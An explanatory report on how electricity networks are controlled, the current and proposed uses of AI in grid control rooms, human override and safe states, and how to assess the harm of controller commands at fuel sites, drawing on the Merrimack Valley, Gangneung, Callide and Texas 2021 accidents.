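# Human override and operating limits in the autonomous control of electricity networks

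## How electricity networks are controlled, and what software now decides

An electricity network carries power from generators to consumers through lines, cables and transformers. The high-voltage transmission network spans a region or a country, and the lower-voltage distribution network supplies streets and factories. The organisation that runs either one is called a system operator, and the people who watch the network and can act on it from the control room are called control-room operators. Software has done part of their work for decades. Some newer programs learn from data, and their developers propose to let them advise on, or eventually take, actions that a person used to choose. How much freedom such a program can safely have depends first on how long anyone has to correct a mistake, which the physics of the network determines.

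### Frequency, voltage and heat

The wires of a network store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. A mismatch changes the frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The standard frequency is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Conventional generators are heavy rotating machines that all turn in step. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole network.

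If the machines hold kinetic energy E and the shortfall is ΔP, frequency f initially drops by ΔP × f / (2E) hertz per second. In an illustrative 50-hertz network whose machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds, losing a one-gigawatt power station would make frequency drop by about 0.17 hertz per second. Britain's statutory band runs from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz, and customers may lose supply at 48.8 hertz, according to *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, an account by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British system. With no response, the illustrative network would leave the band after three seconds and reach 48.8 hertz after about seven. Halving the rotating mass would halve both times. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and do not contribute this kinetic energy by default, so a network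 that relies on them has less time before it reaches these limits unless something else responds faster.

During that stressed week in June 2026, the British frequency stayed between 49.66 and 50.23 hertz, which is within legal limits, but it sometimes left the narrower range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz that NESO aims for. The slides of NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) attribute a growing number of these departures to unexpected movements in power. From 17 June, NESO bought roughly 200 to 400 megawatts more of Dynamic Containment, a service in which contracted units, largely batteries, automatically correct their output within about a second. NESO was still looking for the root cause, but grid operators ordinarily, and sensibly, buy extra margin before they can explain a problem.

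Voltage, by contrast, varies from place to place, so it can be too high in one town and too low in the next. Operators raise or lower it with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work, measured in megavars (Mvar). The voltage drop along a line is approximately (R × P + X × Q) / V, where P is ordinary power, Q is reactive power, V is the voltage, R is the line's resistance and X is its reactance, the opposition to current that comes from its magnetic field. On high-voltage lines X is far larger than R, so the voltage drop depends mainly on Q. In the cables under a street, R matters at least as much as X, so rooftop solar panels that export ordinary power can raise the voltage next door.

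Reactive power is hard to send over long distances because a loaded line consumes much of what it carries, so a surplus in the north does little to relieve a shortage in the south. Capacitors supply reactive power and raise voltage, reactors absorb it and lower voltage, and generators can do either. Low voltage can lead to collapse, and high voltage makes generators disconnect automatically, as in the cascade behind the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

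Heat is the slowest of these constraints to take effect. Current warms a conductor, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever is underneath it. Because this takes time, a line can carry a modest overload for some minutes, but not for hours. Power divides among parallel paths according to their impedance (the combined effect of resistance and reactance), not their ratings, so a line with a low rating can overload while a higher-rated one beside it has spare capacity.

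The N-1 rule exists because power redistributes itself in this way. It requires the network to survive any single contingency, meaning the sudden loss of a line, transformer or generator. Suppose two identical lines join a region with many power stations to a city, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. If they carried 2,000 megawatts between them and one failed, the whole 2,000 would shift to the other. N-1 therefore limits the pair to 1,000 megawatts in total, so operators deliberately leave half the capacity unused. After a real loss, control-room operators have to rearrange the network so that it could survive the next one. For the limits that guard against cascading failure, North American rules allow at most 30 minutes.

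### Control by speed

Each kind of trouble has its own clock, and engineers have built control in layers to match.

| Layer | Typical time | What acts | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Tens of milliseconds to about a tenth of a second | Relays and circuit breakers that cut off faulty equipment | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Automatic regulation | Under a second to a few minutes | Generator governors, batteries, voltage regulators, central software that corrects frequency every few seconds | Control-room operators set targets and watch |
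| Control-room action | About one to 30 minutes | Switching, changes in generator output, capacitors and reactors | Control-room operators decide |
| Scheduling | Hours to days | Forecasts, generator schedules, maintenance plans | Planners and control-room operators approve |

Protection consists of simple, fast devices that disconnect equipment when a measurement passes a set value. No person can intervene in a tenth of a second. People govern the two fast layers by choosing their settings in advance. Economic dispatch is a program that operates between regulation and control-room action. In many American markets, it recalculates every five minutes how much each generator should produce and sends out the result. It uses explicit equations rather than machine learning, and it directs far more power in a day than any experimental AI.

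*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes the two main systems that people in the third layer use. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements and carries commands to equipment. The energy management system uses those measurements to calculate the present state of the network and the state it would be in after each contingency. The control room also receives forecasts of demand and weather, schedules of generation and of exchanges with neighbouring networks, and lists of equipment out of service. Operators can usually open and close circuit breakers, switch capacitors and reactors, adjust transformers and instruct generators from their desks. As a last resort, they can cut off customers.

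Operators have an incomplete picture of the network. SCADA data arrive every few seconds, while phasor measurement units, sensors with precisely synchronised clocks, report several times a second, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. Choi and colleagues point out that generation behind a customer's meter is harder to see and that the control room cannot direct it. When things go wrong, operators also have too much to look at. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck from the same laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki puts an alarm flood at 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The rules are also slow to consult. Choi and colleagues put the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation at 1,926 pages, not counting regional and company manuals.

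### One overloaded line

An everyday example shows how the main terms fit together. An old line, C, now runs alongside the earlier lines A and B and can carry 300 megawatts. On a hot afternoon the city draws 1,130 megawatts through the three lines. A and B carry 400 each, well within their ratings, but C carries 330, which we assume it can stand for 20 minutes before it sags too low. Those 20 minutes are the time budget, the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm. Every step of the response must fit within it, including measurement, calculation, a telephone call, any hesitation and the movement of the breaker.

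Opening C looks like the remedy, since its 330 megawatts would move to the two stronger lines. An autonomous controller is software that chooses and carries out control actions without a person approving each one. Here, it would select and open the breaker on C. If a person had to approve each action, the same program would be an advisory tool. There are several degrees of automation between the two.

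The controller works within operating limits, which are stated bounds on a measured quantity or on the controller's own actions that must hold during operation. "No more than 300 megawatts on C" limits a measurement, while "no more than one switching action in ten minutes" limits the controller itself. The N-1 rule adds a third limit, which opening C would break. A and B would then carry 565 megawatts each, and if A failed, B would have to carry all 1,130, which is 130 too many. A safety filter, a separate check that blocks or corrects any proposed action that would break an operating limit, would block the switch for now. The controller would first have to cut generation at the sending end by 130 megawatts and raise it near the city by the same amount, leaving total supply unchanged. With C open, A and B would then carry 500 each, and either could carry the full 1,000 if the other failed.

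Suppose a control-room operator has just learned of a wildfire under line B, and the software receives no wildfire data. The operator blocks the software from opening C and orders a larger shift of generation instead. This is an override, a person's act that blocks, changes or replaces what an automatic controller is doing. Its value depends on timing, because a breaker can close again within seconds but a large steam unit that has shut down may need hours to return to service.

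If the operator goes further and switches the controller off, the fallback control has to run the corridor. This is the simpler, proven control that takes over when the autonomous controller is stopped or fails; here it would be economic dispatch plus manual switching under written procedures. The safe state is the condition a plant or network is brought to when control is in doubt. Many machines can safely be switched off, but switching off a transmission network causes a blackout, so its safe state has to be a live configuration that meets N-1 and needs no adjustment for a while. Freezing everything would not achieve this in the example, because C would keep heating. After the 20 minutes ran out, it could sag into a tree, and protection would then open it at an unplanned time.

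### What AI does in control rooms in late 2026

Forecasting is the oldest and best-established use of machine learning in power systems. Neural networks for predicting short-term demand were among the first applications, as *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* describes. The best current and detailed account from a system operator is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, with some 1,250 generating units.

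It uses two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the batteries on its system hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible consumers. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead and a week ahead, with hourly updates. The forecast averages several models, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. Any forecast, machine-learned or not, is weakest in extreme conditions. Kroposki notes that in the Texas freeze of February 2021, the forecast for an extreme winter peak was 67 gigawatts and the actual peak was 69.

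A forecast does not operate breakers or generators directly, but it can still affect what they do. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty data fed into economic dispatch, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months under its rule-based checks. It is developing a machine-learning detector to find them sooner. AI did not cause these errors, but they show that an automatic program can turn bad data into an instruction or a price without anyone noticing. The same could happen with a bad forecast. Describing a forecast as "advisory only" is therefore a claim about every step that follows it, and needs to be checked against the final instructions and prices.

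AI is also used for tasks further from real-time operation. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, which operates the largest American transmission system by demand, and the utility Duke Energy have had success with AI in parts of the process for connecting new power plants. PJM had warned in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the technology would not deliver its full potential overnight. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*. Utilities more broadly use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*.

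The best-documented control-room pilot is in outage planning, which is deciding when a line or transformer can come out of service for maintenance. The California Independent System Operator began the pilot in July 2025 with Genie, OATI's software built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described this as the first time an American grid operator had deployed AI to streamline its processes. That is true of generative AI at most, because a month later ERCOT described its machine-learning forecasts as already deployed.

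According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the developers spent months with more than 200 of the operator's staff and trained the models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The tool was meant to reduce the work of handling requests, and a member of the project said it made no predictions. Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* relayed that a full rollout was possible by December 2025 if the tool shortened reviews without reducing reliability. California ISO still calls it a pilot in its *2025 Year in Review*.

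*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support control-room operators in real time. An award shows that someone intends to build a tool, but it usually takes years to learn whether a system operator will trust it on shift.

Research has gone furthest on advice and alarms. The eGridGPT project of Choi and colleagues combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the real network that tests suggestions against the laws of physics before anyone sees them. A person makes the final decision because the software bears no legal responsibility and cannot carry out its own suggestions. In the preliminary test in the 2024 report, a language model only matched equipment names between the real-time and planning models of a network. Kroposki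 sets a larger goal of simulating 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

His slides also show a prototype that sorts alarms and proposes next steps for a person to approve or reject. One prompt is for rerunning a calculation, which changes nothing outside the computer, and another is for changing the output of generators. Both use the same keystroke, which seems a poor design for a tired person during an alarm flood.

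Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing tools with Amazon Web Services in a simulated control room, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics, partly because language models can produce false information when used alone. An official at Argonne National Laboratory said that a new grid model had run computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reported in November. The figure is the laboratory's own and comes from demonstration projects, and speed is weak evidence of accuracy in the rare cases that matter most.

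Closed-loop use, in which a learned model acts on the network with no person in between, is much harder to confirm. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* states that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. It names no operator or system, and conventional automation has isolated faults for years, so the statement is weak evidence of closed-loop use. ERCOT lists no learned model that switches equipment or sets generator output. It lists faster real-time optimisation as a potential use, and says that the limits of language models restrict their reliability in critical applications. The documented uses among these operators and laboratories are limited to forecasts, paperwork, studies and suggestions.

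Several practical obstacles keep them there. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models whose reasoning its experts cannot follow, and also to scattered data and a shortage of staff with the right training. American security rules for critical infrastructure make cloud computing difficult, so control-room models generally have to run on the operator's own machines. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is a nuisance when the system only makes forecasts, but if a controller had opened line C, nobody could establish afterwards whether the action was a mistake.

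There is still pressure for more autonomy, and it is strongest in emergencies, where evidence is scarcest. Kroposki identifies emergencies as the time when assistance is most needed and lists automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. RAND warns that AI could act erratically in emergencies because its training data contain few of them. RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid shared by several operators. As more operators gained AI, overall performance began to decline because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves by the others. This result comes only from simulations, but the mechanism does not require any single AI to malfunction.

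Lucy Yu, Britain's AI Champion for Clean Energy, gathered over 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews for a review of AI in electricity networks (Yu, 2026, *Interim AI Adoption Plan*). The finished review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy alongside a move to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning". Risk-based operation usually means that safety margins vary with the estimated likelihood of a failure, whereas N-1 keeps them fixed. It could free some of the idle capacity on lines A and B, but it would make the network's safety depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

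## Working out the harm when the fuel can burn or explode

Designers need to know how much harm a failure could do as well as how likely it is, because some likely failures do little harm and some rare ones kill people. They should therefore study the harm before anyone gives software the authority to act.

This matters most at sites with a volatile fuel, meaning one that is or readily becomes a flammable gas or vapour. Electricity networks have many such sites. Gas-fired power stations burn natural gas, electrolysers split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electric current, and many large generators use hydrogen as a coolant. Lithium-ion batteries also count, because overheated cells give off flammable gas. The accidents below show what a wrong or missing action can do at these sites, though none of them involved AI.

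### Why a blackout is easier to undo

If a controller wrongly opens a breaker and cuts off a town, the town mostly loses time because someone can usually close the breaker again, but closing a valve after an explosion does not undo the damage.

Long blackouts do kill people, though. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas led to outages that cut power to some homes for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The harm from a blackout becomes irreversible over hours or days, depending on the weather and on who needs the power, whereas a fuel leak can cause irreversible harm in a minute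 or two.

### What it takes for a leak to burn

A gas burns in air only within a certain range of concentrations, because below that range there is too little fuel and above it too little oxygen. NREL, an American laboratory, gives the range as 4 to 75 per cent by volume for hydrogen and 5.3 to 15 per cent for methane, the main component of natural gas. Under ideal conditions a spark of 0.02 millijoules can ignite hydrogen, while methane needs 0.33 millijoules, about 16 times as much. A static shock that a person can just feel carries roughly one millijoule, enough to ignite either gas.

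The upper flammable limit matters when someone ventilates a room to make it safe. Methane at 30 per cent is too rich to burn, but fresh air brings it down through the flammable range. Hydrogen at 30 per cent is already in that range and stays there until ventilation has removed most of it.

According to EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, hydrogen leaks ignite more often than leaks of hydrocarbons such as methane, but well under 100 per cent of the time. In tests at refuelling stations, ignition was much more likely around electrical equipment that was not rated for explosive atmospheres. Choosing rated equipment therefore helps, but a designer working out the worst case should still assume that a leak will ignite. EPRI also lists hydrogen's lower flammability limit of 4 per cent among the quantities that are still somewhat uncertain, which is a good reason to set alarms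 well below that level.

### A leak in a closed room

In an invented example, hydrogen leaks at 0.05 cubic metres a second into a sealed room of 100 cubic metres and mixes evenly with the air. Its concentration rises by about 0.05 percentage points a second. An alarm set at 1 per cent sounds after about 20 seconds, and the mixture becomes flammable after about 80, so a person has about 60 seconds to stop the leak. Methane leaking at the same rate would take about 106 seconds to reach its lower flammable limit.

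Suppose the detector takes 10 seconds to respond, the control-room operator takes 30 seconds to notice the alarm and decide what to do, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. That leaves 10 seconds, but the gas already in the pipe beyond the valve will keep escaping. If that stretch of pipe holds more than half a cubic metre of hydrogen, measured at room pressure, the room becomes flammable even though the valve closed in time.

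If a fan extracts air from the room at rate F and fresh air replaces it, the fuel concentration after t seconds is (Q / F) × (1 − e^(−F × t / V)), where Q is the leak rate and V is the volume of the room. The concentration levels off at Q / F.

| Fan, cubic metres a second | Air changes an hour | Reaches 1% | Reaches 4% | Time for a person to act | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 s | 80 s | 60 s | Keeps rising |
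| 0.5 | 18 | 21 s | 102 s | 81 s | 10% |
| 1 | 36 | 22 s | 161 s | 139 s | 5% |
| 2 | 72 | 26 s | Never | No deadline | 2.5% |

The two smaller fans only delay the concentration reaching 4 per cent. To keep it below that level indefinitely, a fan has to extract more than 1.25 cubic metres a second for this leak, and twice as much for a leak twice as large.

Relying on a fan also creates a new way for a controller to cause harm. Suppose the largest fan has been holding the room at 2.5 per cent when a controller disconnects the fan's circuit because the network is short of power. The air in the room becomes flammable 30 seconds later. The controller's data may show the fan only as a few kilowatts of demand, indistinguishable from an empty office.

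Gas does not mix evenly in a real room either. Hydrogen rises faster than methane or propane, as NREL points out, so it tends to gather under the ceiling. If all of it stayed in the top tenth of the sealed room, that layer would reach 1 per cent after two seconds and 4 per cent after eight. A detector at head height would respond too late, and one on the ceiling would leave only six seconds, so the original 60 seconds is optimistic.

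Batteries can fill an enclosure with flammable gas even when no gas is piped in. In April 2019, a failing cell at the McMicken battery site in Arizona overheated the cells around it, and the gas they vented built up inside the closed container. The gas exploded about three hours later, after firefighters had opened the door, and injured several of them. In January 2025, fire broke out in a 300-megawatt battery hall at Moss Landing in California, and the authorities told about 1,200 people nearby to leave. Damaged batteries there caught fire again the following month.

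### Pressure alarms without remote valves

The gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018 show how little an alarm achieves on its own. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), reconstructs them almost minute by minute.

Fourteen stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi for the local network that supplied homes. Each station had two regulators in series, one working and one backup, and each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line. A crew was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, both sensing lines still ran to the old main. When the crew isolated that main shortly before 4 p.m., its pressure fell, and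 both regulators opened to raise it again. The gas went into the new main, where the regulators had no sensing lines, so they kept opening until high-pressure gas was flowing into the low-pressure network.

The NTSB tested the regulators afterwards and found that they worked as designed. The backup gave no protection because a single act had defeated both devices, which engineers call a common mode failure. An autonomous controller would fail in the same way if its main calculation and its backup relied on the same bad measurement.

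A monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, recorded the sudden rise in pressure at 3:57 p.m. The first high-pressure alarm came at 4:04, and by 4:06 the employee on duty had telephoned a technician in Massachusetts. That was quick, but two minutes is twice the time available in the hypothetical hydrogen room. The Lawrence fire department learned of the emergency at 4:11. The centre could monitor the pressure but could not change it remotely, so technicians had to drive to the stations. One began shutting down the Winthrop Avenue regulators at 4:30, and it took until 7:24 to close the valves for the whole network.

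One person died, 22 people went to hospital, and the fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. The gas company cut off 10,894 customers, and most of those in the affected area had no gas until mid-December.

Remote valves would have helped, but perhaps less than the timeline suggests. The construction crew saw smoke within minutes of isolating the main, so some fires would probably have started anyway. The employee in Ohio would also have had to work out which of 14 stations was at fault, or else shut them all. The NTSB put more weight on the design of the network, and recommended a federal requirement for overpressure protection that no single human error or equipment failure could defeat. It also listed precautions the company could have taken during the work, including relief valves, valves that slam shut on high pressure, and staff at critical points ready to close valves by hand. When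 harm begins within minutes, pressure-limiting hardware is a better safeguard than a faster telephone call. The rebuilt network has a regulator at every customer's meter, so high pressure in the main is very unlikely to reach many homes at once.

### A low setting that filled a tank with oxygen

Software that controls a fuel plant may also cause harm by issuing a command that seems cautious. In May 2019, three hydrogen tanks exploded at an experimental plant in Gangneung, South Korea, killing two people and injuring six. At the plant, solar panels powered a 200-kilowatt electrolyser, the tanks stored the hydrogen it produced, and fuel cells turned the hydrogen back into electricity. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership, which publishes a European database of hydrogen accidents, summarises the preliminary findings of the South Korean legal investigation.

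The electrolyser had to run at about half its rated power or more, but the solar panels often supplied less. At low power, oxygen passed through the membrane meant to keep the two gases apart, and it collected in the hydrogen tank. A low setting can be worse than a high one because there is less hydrogen to dilute the oxygen. Suppose, for illustration, that oxygen seeps across at a constant rate equal to 1 per cent of the hydrogen output at full power. At half power the hydrogen output halves, so oxygen makes up about 2 per cent of the gas. At one-sixth power it makes up nearly 6 per cent.

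The investigators took 6 per cent oxygen as the explosive threshold and static electricity as the likely source of the spark. The threshold is consistent with NREL's figures. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations up to 75 per cent, and at that limit the other 25 per cent is air, so the mixture is about 5 per cent oxygen.

There was time to prevent this explosion, and an override would easily have worked if anyone had been willing to use it. The plant's staff had measured more than 3 per cent oxygen but kept the plant running because they needed 1,000 hours of operation to complete a validation test. The final design had left out a device for removing oxygen, probably to save money, and the safety team had not done the required daily tests of hydrogen quality.

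These findings come from an informal translation of a prosecutor's report, and no final technical report had appeared when the database entry was written. South Korea's Supreme Court has since ordered five organisations to pay more than 10 billion won in compensation. It held that they could have foreseen the danger and had failed to install oxygen monitors and removers. The ruling supports the main outline of the findings.

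Kim's *Hydrogen Tank Explosion in Gangneung, South Korea* (2019) reports that the blast had the force of about 50 kilograms of TNT and damaged buildings more than 100 metres away. No fire followed, so the pressure wave caused all the damage. Any count of people at risk should therefore include those outside the fence.

The same mixture can form for reasons other than low power. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership also records a series of explosions at a research installation on a snowy day at minus 5 degrees. The pipe that released oxygen to the atmosphere had frozen, and the oxygen passed through the electrolyte tank into the hydrogen store. A minimum power setting would not have prevented these explosions, but an oxygen sensor linked to an automatic shutdown could have caught both this fault and the low-power one.

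### Contradictory readings at Callide

The failure of Callide C4, a hydrogen-cooled generator at a coal-fired station in Queensland, Australia, took longer and spread across the network. On 25 May 2021, the unit lost the direct-current supply to its control and protection equipment, and then its alternating-current supply. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) describes what happened next in its incident report, *Trip of multiple generators and lines in Central Queensland* (2021).

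At 1:33 p.m. unit C4 stopped producing power, but its circuit breaker stayed closed. The generator ran as a motor, drawing about 50 megawatts and 300 Mvar of reactive power from the network. Data from the power station still showed it producing 278 megawatts, while data from the nearby Calvale substation showed it consuming power. At 1:44 a neighbouring unit, C3, tripped, and CS Energy, which operates the station, confirmed a fire in the turbine hall. CS Energy's trading room told AEMO that both units had tripped, although C4 was still connected.

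At 2:06 the unit developed a fault that its own protection did not detect. Lines feeding Calvale disconnected, nine large generating units tripped or lost their output, and central Queensland lost about 2,300 megawatts of supply. The link to New South Wales overloaded and opened. Queensland's frequency fell to about 48.53 hertz, and the state lost 2,275 megawatts of demand, most of it cut off by automatic relays. Nobody died, but C4's turbine and generator were damaged beyond repair. A union official described a 300-kilogram piece of metal lodged in the roof, according to the engineering magazine Create. The unit did not return to service until 2024.

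AEMO concluded that inconsistent observations had kept everyone involved, including its own staff, from appreciating how serious the situation was. They had 33 minutes, which is long for this kind of accident, but they had no way to decide which reading to trust.

They could have acted without settling that question. If C4 really had been producing 278 megawatts, the network would have lost that output when they opened its connection at Calvale, but it had just coped with losing about 417 megawatts from C3. If C4 was running as a motor, every extra minute risked the machine and everything connected to it. Disconnecting it by mistake would have done far less harm than leaving it connected by mistake. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the turbine may already have been past saving, but disconnecting C4 before 2:06 would probably have spared the rest of the network.

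AEMO's report does not establish how much the hydrogen added to the damage, because AEMO was reviewing the network's response and left the root cause inside the station to a separate investigation. The assessment should still include the hydrogen, because it can escape from a hydrogen-cooled generator if the oil pumps lose power. These pumps supply the pressurised oil that normally seals the gap where the shaft leaves the casing.

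CS Energy and the transmission company have since agreed a procedure for opening the connections at Calvale at the station's request. AEMO also asked generating companies to consider backup protection with its own direct-current supply in the station's switchyard. CS Energy's *Callide Unit C4 recovery* reports improvements to the company's protection and power supplies. Create reports that an external investigator criticised the company's culture and found that it "did not value or practise effective process safety".

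### When one safe state threatens another

A plant with volatile fuel is usually safest when it is shut down, with the valves closed and the fuel isolated, but a transmission network has to stay live. The N-1 rule normally makes both possible, because it requires the network to keep running after the loss of any single component. A gas-fired station can therefore shut down at the first sign of a leak without prior approval.

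A shutdown that protects one plant can endanger the grid when many plants shut down for the same reason. Early on 15 February 2021, the Texas freeze was disabling one generator after another, and the grid's frequency was falling. Control-room operators at ERCOT started cutting off customers at 1:20 a.m. According to FERC and NERC, the operators at one point had nine minutes to prevent relays from disconnecting about 17,000 megawatts of generation. Those relays protect generating units from running at low frequency. Each would have put its own unit into a safe state, but disconnecting all those units could have blacked out the whole system.

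ERCOT's cuts eventually reached 20,000 megawatts and saved the network, but they also cut power to some of the gas industry. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many of the generators still running needed gas. Most of the gas sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not designated as critical customers, so nothing protected them from the cuts. Less gas meant less generation, which could require more cuts.

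This feedback made the crisis worse but did not start it. Loss of power accounted for 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production, while freezing and other effects of the weather accounted for 58 per cent. The 23.5 per cent includes losses from power lines that the storm brought down, which FERC and NERC could not separate from the deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had suffered outages or reduced output before the first customer lost power. Lost power caused 15 per cent of the decline at gas-processing plants on 14 February, before the cuts, and 21 per cent on 17 February, when the decline was at its worst. That rise suggests that the cuts had a moderate effect.

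An autonomous controller would struggle to learn from its own results that cutting power to a gas field can reduce the fuel supply to power stations. Gas stored underground and in pipelines can keep the stations running for a while after a well stops. If the controller measured success by the grid's frequency over the next five minutes, it would rate cutting power to a gas field as highly as cutting power to a shopping centre. Someone therefore has to tell it which circuits power the fuel supply.

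Texas passed a law that year requiring its regulators to write rules for designating critical gas sites, and only sites prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. That condition makes sense because protecting the supply to a frozen well would achieve nothing. But every further exemption leaves fewer circuits to share the cuts, so other customers stay without power for longer. ERCOT's network has to keep at least 25 per cent of demand available for automatic disconnection, and hospitals and police stations are already exempt from manual cuts.

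During the Merrimack Valley gas emergency, the gas company first asked the electric utility to cut power to the area at about 5:20 p.m., so that electrical equipment would not ignite the escaped gas. Without power, some residents could not continue medical treatment at home and had to go to hospital. According to the NTSB, the utility followed a special procedure when it restored power over the following days, and fire crews stood by in case houses caught fire. Software that automatically restores a dead circuit is useful after an ordinary fault, but here it could have started more fires.

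The best arrangement lets the fuel plant shut itself down whenever its own measurements require it, through an independent safety system that the network controller cannot block. The network must then carry enough reserve to cover the largest group of plants that one cause could shut down together, which may be far more than the single loss that N-1 covers. The network controller should also choose only among operating points that the plant has declared safe. For a 200-kilowatt electrolyser like the one at Gangneung, those would be zero, with the tanks isolated, or anything from about 100 kilowatts up. The plant should refuse a request to run at 50 kilowatts, even when that would help a network short of power.

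### Rating the consequences

Engineers can trace how faults turn into accidents using failure modes and effects analysis, a method dating from the 1950s in which they work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The NTSB concluded that such an analysis would have revealed the error that caused the Merrimack Valley explosions. The gas company had considered only one risk to its sensing lines, damage from digging. A search of past accidents would have shown the risk it missed, because a nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

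The same approach works for a controller's commands. The procedure below is a suggestion rather than a published standard.

1. List every command the controller can give, including indirect ones such as cutting off the circuit that feeds a fan. Include doing nothing, and sending a sensible command too late or to the wrong device.
2. Follow each one to the worst harm it could credibly cause. Assume that devices sharing a sensor or a power supply fail together.
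3. Rate the severity, from lost output through damaged equipment to injury and death.
4. Rate the speed by the time budget, counted from the first usable warning.
5. Establish what would reverse the harm. It could be another command, a repair lasting months, or nothing.
6. Count the people exposed at the busiest hour, including neighbours and the firefighters who would respond.
7. Rate the emergency shutdown in the same way, including its effect on the network.

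| Command | Worst credible harm | Time available | What reverses it | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a street for an hour on a mild evening | Inconvenience for most | Hours | Closing the breaker | Residents |
| Keep the same street off for two days in a hard freeze | Deaths | Hours | Nothing | Residents |
| Disconnect one generator that may be healthy | Lost output | Depends on reserves | Restarting it | Few, if reserves are adequate |
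| Run a Gangneung-type electrolyser at a quarter of its power | Tank explosion | Unknown without an oxygen sensor | Nothing | Staff and neighbours |
| Switch off the largest fan in the leaking room | Explosion | 30 seconds | Nothing | Anyone in or near the room |

It is safer to require a safeguard whenever any one of the four ratings is unacceptable than to turn the ratings into numbers and multiply them, which can hide the worst cases. Any command that could kill someone then needs a safeguard, however few people are exposed. Suppose each scale runs from 1 to 4. A slow build-up of gas that could kill the only technician on site might score 4 for severity, 4 for irreversibility, 1 for speed and 1 for people exposed. Multiplied together, these scores give 16, the same result as for a moderate nuisance that scores 2 on every scale.

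This rule could put almost every command at a fuel site in the top category, because someone can imagine a way for almost any command to lead to an explosion. The remedy is to require evidence for each step from the command to the explosion, either a calculation like the one for the hydrogen room or a record of the same thing happening elsewhere. Likelihood also matters, but it belongs in a separate calculation of how much protection each layer adds, and a low estimate should not remove a deadly outcome from the list.

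The time available then determines whether a person can provide the safeguard. Once the fan in the leaking room stops, 30 seconds is not enough for someone in a distant control room to notice an alarm, understand it and act. The room therefore needs an automatic shutdown, or the controller must be unable to switch off the fan. Callide's 33 minutes were enough for a person to act, provided that they had trustworthy readings and permission to disconnect the unit.

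The ratings also go out of date when the plant changes. The Merrimack Valley crew had completed 12 similar connections on the same project without an accident. The thirteenth was the first to involve abandoning the old main, and the instructions did not mention the sensing lines attached to it.

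## Working out the harm when generation is spread over many small units

At Callide the danger came from one large machine, and the N-1 rule exists to cover the sudden loss of a machine like that. Distributed generation, meaning many small generators such as rooftop solar panels connected to local networks, is safer as long as the units fail independently, because losing any one of them matters little.

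Suppose 1,000 solar plants of one megawatt each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any given hour. On average ten fail, and the chance of losing more than 30 is well under one in a million. A single 1,000-megawatt station with the same failure rate loses its entire output in one hour out of a hundred. But if all 1,000 plants have protection that disconnects them at the same voltage, one disturbance that reaches this voltage disconnects all 1,000 megawatts within a second or so. Engineers call this common-cause tripping. The same kind of failure happened on a much smaller scale in Merrimack Valley, where one act defeated two regulators.

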